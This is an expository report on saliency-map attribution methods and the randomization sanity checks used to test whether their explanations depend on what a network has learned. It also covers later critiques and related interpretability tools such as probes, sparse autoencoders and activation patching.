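# Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps and the Testing of Interpretability Claims

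## What saliency maps and mechanistic explanations claim to show

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to a machine learning model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels and the map is usually shown as a heat map. If the classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a branch "junco", high scores on the bird suggest that the label depends on the bird rather than the branch. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular saliency methods produce nearly the same map after random numbers replace everything the network has learned. This result raised the general question of what counts as evidence for an explanation of a network. The same question arises in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal features and computations.

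### Classifiers, weights and gradients

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of the internal layers are called the network's activations.

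The weights start out random. Training adjusts them and the added constants in small steps until the network labels its training images correctly, so everything the network has learned from data is in those weights and constants. A freshly initialized network has the same architecture but has learned nothing about birds.

The gradient of $S_c$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Each entry gives the rate at which the class score changes when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter and every other pixel stays the same. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in a single backward pass.

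### Five attribution methods

An attribution method is a procedure that produces importance scores; a saliency map is its output for an image. The oldest of the five methods that matter here uses the gradient itself:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient as a saliency map by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but its gradient at any one image gives a linear approximation near that image. To make the map, they took the absolute value of each entry in the gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels.

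**Gradient times input** multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel value it belongs to (the symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication):

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observed in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value improves the look of the maps. The product estimates, to first order, how much the score would fall if that pixel were set to zero.

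Both methods break down where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that represents absence, for images typically a black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

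$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the whole change in $S_c$. The scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

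**Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass. When an ordinary gradient travels back through a ReLU, it stops wherever the ReLU was inactive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also stopped it wherever the signal coming back from the layer above was negative. If $f^l$ denotes the activations of a ReLU layer and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from above, the rule is

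$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\; \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\; R^{l+1},$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting pictures are crisp, with clean outlines of eyes and fur. They are no longer gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves pointed out, so nobody can read a value in them as the effect of changing a pixel.

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative values:

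$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

with $Z$ the number of cells in a grid. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, but it separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture whichever animal one asks about, while Grad-CAM marks the right one. To get fine detail and class separation together, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. They called the product **Guided Grad-CAM**.

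### A linear example

The model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has two inputs and no hidden layers. At the point $x = (1, 0.5)$, its output is 2. Its gradient is $(3, -2)$ at every point. Gradient times input is $(3 \times 1, -2 \times 0.5) = (3, -1)$. Because the gradient is constant, averaging it along a path doesn't change it, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives $(3, -1)$. These two scores add up to 2, as completeness requires. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients would give $(0, -1)$, because the first input then equals its baseline.

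For a linear model with weights $w$, the general formula is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. Adebayo and colleagues print it with an extra factor of one half, which is a mistake because it would make the scores in the example add up to 1 instead of 2. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not apply here because the model has no ReLU or convolutional layer.

The gradient measures how much the output would change with a small change in an input, while gradient times input estimates how much that input contributed to the output. The two can therefore rank the same inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, so the next dollar is better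 invested there. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input ranks the first higher, because it contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second contributes $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but a user who doesn't know which quantity a heat map shows can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The worst case they describe is an explanation that is very plausible but not at all faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a sensible-looking account of the reasons, and wrongly believes that the account reflects the model's reasoning.

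Anyone can check a map of a two-variable linear model by hand, but nobody knows the right map for a network with millions of weights, and the obvious substitutes are all flawed. Human judges can't supply the answer because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that people prefer maps that match their own expectations. Hand-drawn outlines of the object are also unreliable, because if a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water.

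An explanation can help users even if it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's behavior.

A more direct approach is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. But an image with deleted pixels may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate the effects of such damage from flaws in the model or the attribution method. The outcome can also depend on how many pixels are deleted. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a method that blanks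 out one pixel at a time, using a network that classifies handwritten digits. The pixels chosen by the one-at-a-time method had a larger effect on the score for the first few deletions, but after about twenty, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing each method's map with a reference map, which they made by covering patches of an image and recording the change in score. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps over 2,510 images. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation at 0.261, compared with 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These correlations are weak, and Guided Grad-CAM was among the methods that later failed the 2018 test.

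Mathematical requirements such as completeness narrow the choice but do not settle it. Completeness requires the scores to add up to a single number determined by the prediction, but an image with $d$ pixels needs $d$ scores, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. In the linear example, the scores $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ both add up to 2. Further requirements rule out some of the alternatives, but Wang and colleagues warn that a method may meet them all and still give useless explanations.

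Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and they called for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Researchers still rely on proxy measures whose results can change from one task or model to another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

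### Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and patching

Mechanistic interpretability studies the activations between a model's input and output, today mostly in language models. Four of its tools recur in this report.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. To test whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews, a researcher runs many reviews through it and saves each one's activation vector $h$ from some layer. The researcher then trains a simple model, such as $p = \sigma(v \cdot h + b)$, to predict "positive" or "negative" from $h$ alone, where $v$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The language model stays fixed. High accuracy on new reviews shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not whether the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons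 of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this limit among the known weaknesses of probing.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one proposed reason is that networks store more features than they have neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations. An SAE is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original from it as $\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective:

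$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right].$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total size of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each unit of $z$ is a **latent**, and researchers often read a latent as one concept. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of the activation vector, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will lead the latents to match the network's real features, but the objective does not reward latents for being meaningful.

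There are too many latents for people to inspect them all, so a language model labels them. It reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "legal terminology". The **auto-interpretability score** measures how well that description predicts where the latent is active in other passages. It does not test what the latent does inside the network.

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components said to produce a particular behaviour, such as the few attention heads (units that move information between words) that let a model complete a sentence with the right name. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

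One way to find such components is **activation patching**, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". A researcher saves one activation from the Eiffel Tower run, inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run, and lets the rest of the computation run. Let $m$ be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If $m$ is $-4$ for the Colosseum, $+4$ for the Eiffel Tower and $+2$ after the swap, the patch has moved $m$ 6/8, or 75 percent, of the way from its Colosseum value to its Eiffel Tower value. Unlike a probe, patching changes the computation, so it gives evidence about what the network uses.

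### What the method returns when there is nothing to find

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the experiment and recommends the same kind of control for neural networks.

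Such a control needs a **null model**, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Researchers can easily make one for a neural network by keeping the architecture and replacing the weights with random numbers, or by training the network on shuffled labels so that it can't learn the real relation between images and classes. They then apply the same method to the null model. A network with random weights still transforms the input and passes much of it along, so a probe may read some sentiment from its activations. An accuracy of 80 percent on the trained model is therefore much stronger evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment if the random copy gives 50 percent than if it gives 78. Researchers can make the same comparison for a heat map, a dictionary of latents or a circuit to see what the method would have returned if the network had learned nothing.

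## The 2018 randomization experiments

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods against two null models. In the **parameter randomization test**, they computed a method's map for an image on a trained network, replaced some or all of the weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. In the **label randomization test**, they trained a second network of the same architecture on the same images with shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. Maps that depend on what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests, so a method whose maps hardly change can't help anyone find out what the network learned.

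### Randomizing the weights

They worked mainly with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, beginning at the output. They first re-drew the weights of the layer that produces the class scores, then those of the block below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. They called this cascading randomization. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained, to see how much a map depends on each layer.

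The early stages of the cascade are the most informative. The last layer turns the network's internal features into class scores, so randomizing its weights ruins the predictions even though the lower layers still respond to features such as feathers and fur. A map that stays the same at this stage cannot faithfully explain the prediction, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie*.

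Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller networks, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). One network had two convolutional layers, and the other had only fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Before randomization, the convolutional network labelled 99.2 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly, and the fully connected network 98.7 percent.

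### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on the small networks. They shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of them. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its picture, so a network can reach that figure only by memorizing the training set. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing.

Unlike a network with random weights, this null model has been trained. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate its use with a network that diagnoses patients from CT scans. If the explanations are the same whether the network was trained on correct or randomly assigned diagnoses, they cannot be about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

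A peer reviewer of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" was not fully convinced by this reasoning, because the same visual features could help a network both classify an image and memorize it. A faithful map would then look similar in both cases. The reviewer agreed that one would still hope to see a difference.

### Four measures of similarity

Judging by eye whether two heat maps are alike is unreliable, so Adebayo and colleagues also computed four numbers. Two of them are Spearman rank correlations. To compute one, a researcher ranks all the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two lists of ranks:

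$$\rho(E, E') = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(E), \text{rank}(E')\big).$$

The result is $+1$ if the pixels are in the same order in both maps, $-1$ if the order is exactly reversed, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on the signed scores, where positive scores count as evidence for the class and negative scores as evidence against it, and once on the absolute values, which keep only the strength of each score.

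For the ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two pictures. The other measure correlates histograms of gradients, which record the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a picture. These gradients are differences between neighbouring pixels of the map, not derivatives of a class score. To check the scale, they compared the gradient saliency maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

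Signed and absolute scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of maps. Take a linear model and an image of six pixels, $x = (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0)$, a short bright stroke on black. Suppose the weights on the two non-zero pixels are $(1, -2)$ before randomization and $(-1, 1.5)$ after. Gradient times input then gives

$$E = (0, 0, 0, 0.5, -2, 0), \qquad E' = (0, 0, 0, -0.5, 1.5, 0).$$

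By absolute value, the fifth pixel ranks first in both maps, the fourth ranks second, and the four black pixels tie for last. The ranks are identical, so the correlation is $+1$. When the signs are kept, the fourth pixel has the highest score before randomization and the lowest after it, the reverse is true of the fifth, and the black pixels stay in the middle, so the correlation is $-1$.

The weights on the black pixels have no effect because they are multiplied by zero. Black pixels therefore rank last by absolute value whatever the model has learned, and the absolute correlation in this example is at least 0.92 for any non-zero weights. The signed correlation can fall below that, and it averages zero over many draws if every random weight is as likely to be positive as negative.

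Photographs contain few exact zeros, but the same effect can appear in a weaker form. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images pixel by pixel with two unrelated random vectors, as stand-ins for two noisy gradients, and found that the image still dominated both products. A method that multiplies the input by the gradient could therefore return little more than the input when the gradient is noisy, as it tends to be. A reviewer of the paper attributed the problem to the way such products treat zero as a special value. This makes some sense on MNIST, where zero means there is no pen stroke, but in a photograph zero is just black, and there is no reason to treat black pixels as less important than grey or white ones.

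### Which methods passed

The table gives the outcome of cascading randomization on Inception v3.

| Method | Look of the map | Order of the signed scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | lost | passed |
| Grad-CAM | changes, but less | the map has no negative scores | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | almost unchanged | kept | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost unchanged | kept | failed |
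| Integrated gradients | largely kept | lost | split |
| Gradient times input | largely kept | lost | split |

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of the bird in the junco photograph was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation on absolute values all stayed high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. A person who looks only at where the map lights up would therefore mistake the randomized network for the trained one, even though the signs are scrambled. Researchers still disagree about which comparison is right.

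Guided backpropagation failed most strikingly. Adebayo and colleagues also tested an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and they could hardly tell its guided backpropagation map from the map of a copy with completely random weights.

The original paper overstated its result, however, by describing guided backpropagation as completely invariant to the weights. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the experiment, and they confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction. Guided backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but its map becomes distorted once the randomization reaches the lower ones. Even then, the map from a fully random network closely resembles the input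 image, so Adebayo and colleagues did not change their overall findings.

The finding that Guided Grad-CAM failed is less certain. A reviewer of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted paper matched the guided backpropagation maps pixel for pixel, which should be impossible. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In one picture, however, it was nonzero in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. A correctly computed Guided Grad-CAM map would at least change with its Grad-CAM factor.

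Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the gradient did. Adebayo and colleagues describe it as less sensitive, and its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

In the label test, gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but on a network trained with random labels they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, which a viewer could easily have found plausible. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the digit, but many of the scores changed sign.

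The oldest and simplest saliency method passed both tests, so it is wrong to say that saliency methods in general failed. Other papers help explain how the broader claim took hold. Gupta and Arora (2019) write that the 2018 experiments cast doubt on the validity of "many of these methods", without saying which ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) went further in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that networks with random weights and networks with learned weights produce similar explanations, and their abstract made no exception for any method. Sundararajan and Taly responded in *A Note about* (2018) with an objection based on the signs of the scores. The full paper replaced the general claim with separate results for each method, and Adebayo and colleagues ended it by hoping it would lead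 to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Edges from an untrained network

If a saliency map looks much the same after the model's weights are randomized, its content must come from something other than the weights. Adebayo and colleagues looked for that source in the image by comparing several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The pictures were strikingly similar, most of all for guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often run along the object that the classifier names, so a viewer who expects an explanation can mistake an edge picture for one.

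To show how a network that has learned nothing can produce edges, they analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ equal 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. Away from the borders, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

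For a fixed filter, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a region of even brightness, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there has the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and the derivative usually changes too.

This is easy to check in one dimension, using a long row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 3 on the right. Each filter unit adds the brightness of its own pixel and its left neighbour, then subtracts the brightness of its right neighbour. Every unit has a positive sum except the one at the last dark pixel, where $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$ and the ReLU switches off. The derivative is therefore 1 at every pixel except the three around the step, where it is 0, 0 and 2. These filter weights are arbitrary, but they still mark the edge. Some other weights, such as three positive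 ones, would not mark it because no ReLU would switch off.

Reviewers had doubts about this part of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues. One remarked that a one-layer convolutional network is little more than edge detection followed by pooling, so a map full of edges might explain it correctly. Another noted that the maps of the bird also highlight many parts that aren't edges. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers.

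The derivation also doesn't explain why some methods passed and others failed, because it concerns the plain gradient, which passed. In the one-layer network, every ReLU feeds into the output with a weight of $+1$. The backward signal is therefore never negative, so guided backpropagation removes nothing and gives the same map as the plain gradient. The two methods differ only where some weights above a ReLU are negative.

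The architecture can supply more than edges. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment in which a classifier trained on the features of a random three-layer convolutional network misclassified only 2 percent of MNIST test digits. Small filters applied in the same way across the whole image preserve much of the input before any training, so the architecture is, in statistical terms, a strong prior. Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that saliency maps mostly reflect the lower layers, where this prior has the greatest influence. The full paper later added that such a map could still be informative about the architecture, but that people should use it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

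### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Researchers had noticed the problem with guided backpropagation before 2018. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi studied a close relative of it and the older method it derives from. When they kept the image fixed and changed the neuron that the saliency map was supposed to explain, the map barely changed, especially for neurons in deep layers. They concluded that the map depends mainly on information kept from the forward pass, such as which ReLUs the image had activated. They also used a network with random weights for comparison, to show that the size of the area visible in the map comes from the architecture, not from the data or the learned weights.

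Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, then proved a result for random networks. Their basic model has one convolutional layer with many filters $w^{(i)}$, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer with output weights $V$. If $y^{(j)}$ stands for the $j$-th small patch of the image, the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} V_{ij,k}\, \text{ReLU}\big(w^{(i)} \cdot y^{(j)}\big).$$

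All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

In the gradient, patch $j$ receives a sum over the filters that respond to it, and each of these filters counts with its output weight $V$. Guided backpropagation discards the negative output weights and so replaces $V$ with $\text{ReLU}(V)$. With many filters, both sums come close to their averages, and because $V$ and $w$ are independent, each average splits into a product:

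$$\text{gradient:} \quad \mathbb{E}[V]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = 0,$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(V)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The filters that respond to a patch all have a positive dot product with it, so their average points in the direction of the patch. In the gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel this average and leave random noise. Guided backpropagation has no negative weights, so it produces a scaled copy of each patch, and the overlapping copies add up to an approximate copy of the image that does not depend on the class $k$.

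Small filters help because a few hundred random filters can cover the possible directions of a small patch fairly well. Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters with 27 weights (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. Their experimental results are consistent with this. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat on a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise on a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

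The theorem does not apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent draws. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so they remove patches without edges. Later convolutional layers remove other patches, leaving a partial copy of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is almost the same for every class. In VGG-16, a trained ImageNet network, they found that tracing back from different units of the first fully connected layer produces nearly the same picture, so the way the last layers combine those units hardly affects the result.

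They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images by computing maps for two randomly chosen classes and measuring the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. In another experiment they changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

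They also loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture whether the fully connected layers on top were trained or random. The early convolutional layers had the largest effect. The later correction to the 2018 experiments describes the same pattern, in which the picture depends little on the top layers but is visibly distorted once the lower ones change.

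### Other modified backward passes

Guided backpropagation is one of many methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule for sending scores backwards. Another large family, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP, PatternAttribution and several others on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that most such rules have the same problem, with every method except DeepLIFT giving maps that hardly depended on the later layers. However, the simplest LRP rule equals gradient times input on ordinary ReLU networks and does not have this problem.

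Their explanation for several of these methods is a fact about matrices. A widely used rule passes only positive contributions backwards, so each layer $l$ acts on the scores from above as a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries:

$$r_l = Z_l^+\, r_{l+1}.$$

A long chain of such multiplications produces the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix $c\gamma^T$ as more of them are multiplied. Multiplying any vector $v$ by this matrix gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, a multiple of $c$. The starting vector holds all the information about the chosen class, but because software normally rescales a saliency map before displaying it, that vector can affect at most the sign of the picture.

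The convergence can be fast. Suppose that every layer multiplies by

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and compare a signal that starts entirely on one unit, $(1, 0)$, with one that starts entirely on the other, $(0, 1)$. After one layer they have become $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, after two $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$, and after three $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises from 0 to 0.8, then to 0.976 and 0.997. Three layers are enough to make the two starting points nearly impossible to tell apart.

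Sixt and colleagues measured the same cosine in real networks, starting from random vectors at the top. It reached at least 0.99 for the affected methods. On a network with only six layers, the median for the positive-only rule was within one millionth of 1. They also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

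DeepLIFT compares an image with a reference input. It keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets them influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. They concluded that negative scores are essential.

The matrix argument does not cover guided backpropagation, because the extra ReLU in its backward pass makes the procedure nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for that case. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory for both groups, based on how the backward signal aligns with the input.

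Sixt and colleagues also suggest why so few people had noticed. With no correct map to compare against, people could easily blame the network when a map looked wrong. And most of the standard test images show only one object, so a map that marks the same object for every class rarely looks wrong.

### What follows from failing or passing

Adebayo and colleagues explain their tests in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave an explanation unchanged. Every method has some invariances, but a method is unsuitable for a task that requires its explanations to respond to those changes. Debugging a network, for example, requires maps that depend on its weights, since any bug it has learned is in the weights. Guided backpropagation is of little use for finding a fault in the final layer because its maps are largely insensitive to that layer's weights.

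The same invariance may be harmless elsewhere. Sixt and colleagues mention diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The disease affects the whole brain and simple local features are enough to predict it, so a map that depends only on the lower layers might still mark the relevant tissue. A failure also counts against a method only if the comparison is fair, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded the 2018 results.

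Passing the tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A program that uses the network's weights to seed a random picture would produce a new picture whenever the weights changed, so it would pass both tests without explaining anything. A method that always returned the gradient for the wrong class would do the same. Passing is therefore necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues wrote at the time that the tests could identify bad explanations but not really identify good ones, and that methods designed to score well on them would not take the field much further.

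*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) was one of two studies from that year that had looked for the opposite fault, a map that changes when it should stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the input data in a way that did not affect the model, and many methods then gave different attributions. They proposed that a reliable method should be as insensitive to such a shift as the model is, a requirement they called input invariance. A method that passes the randomization tests may still fail this requirement, because those tests keep the image fixed and change the network.

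Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made small changes to images that kept the predicted label the same but produced a very different saliency map (*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, 2017). They did not conclude that the methods were broken. A faithful gradient map has to differ between two nearly identical images if the network's response to tiny changes differs sharply between them.

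## Objections to the randomization test and attempts to repair it

Most critics of the parameter randomization test accept its principle that an explanation should depend on the network it explains. They dispute how to compare two maps, which images to use and which weights to randomize. These choices determine whether integrated gradients passes, and with some choices even guided backpropagation passes.

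### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients, wrote *A Note about* in reply to the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They examined only integrated gradients on MNIST digits and blamed the reported similarity between the saliency maps of trained and random networks on two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had taken the absolute value of every score and had included pixels that score zero on every network.

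With a black baseline, these are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST picture. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, while the remaining scores are positive and in unrelated order. For a large image, the rank correlation between the maps is then about

$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 percent are, so a correlation close to 1 is not evidence that the maps match on the digit itself.

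Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on a small convolutional network and averaged the results over 50 images. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation fell to 0. When they used absolute values and left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the brightness of each pixel. Multiplying the images by random vectors instead of gradients gave an average correlation of 0.424. A correlation of about 0.4 would therefore be expected even if the two networks' gradients had nothing in common.

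They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. On the trained network, the scores marked whole strokes of a digit. After randomization the strokes broke up, and parts of an 8 changed from positive to negative.

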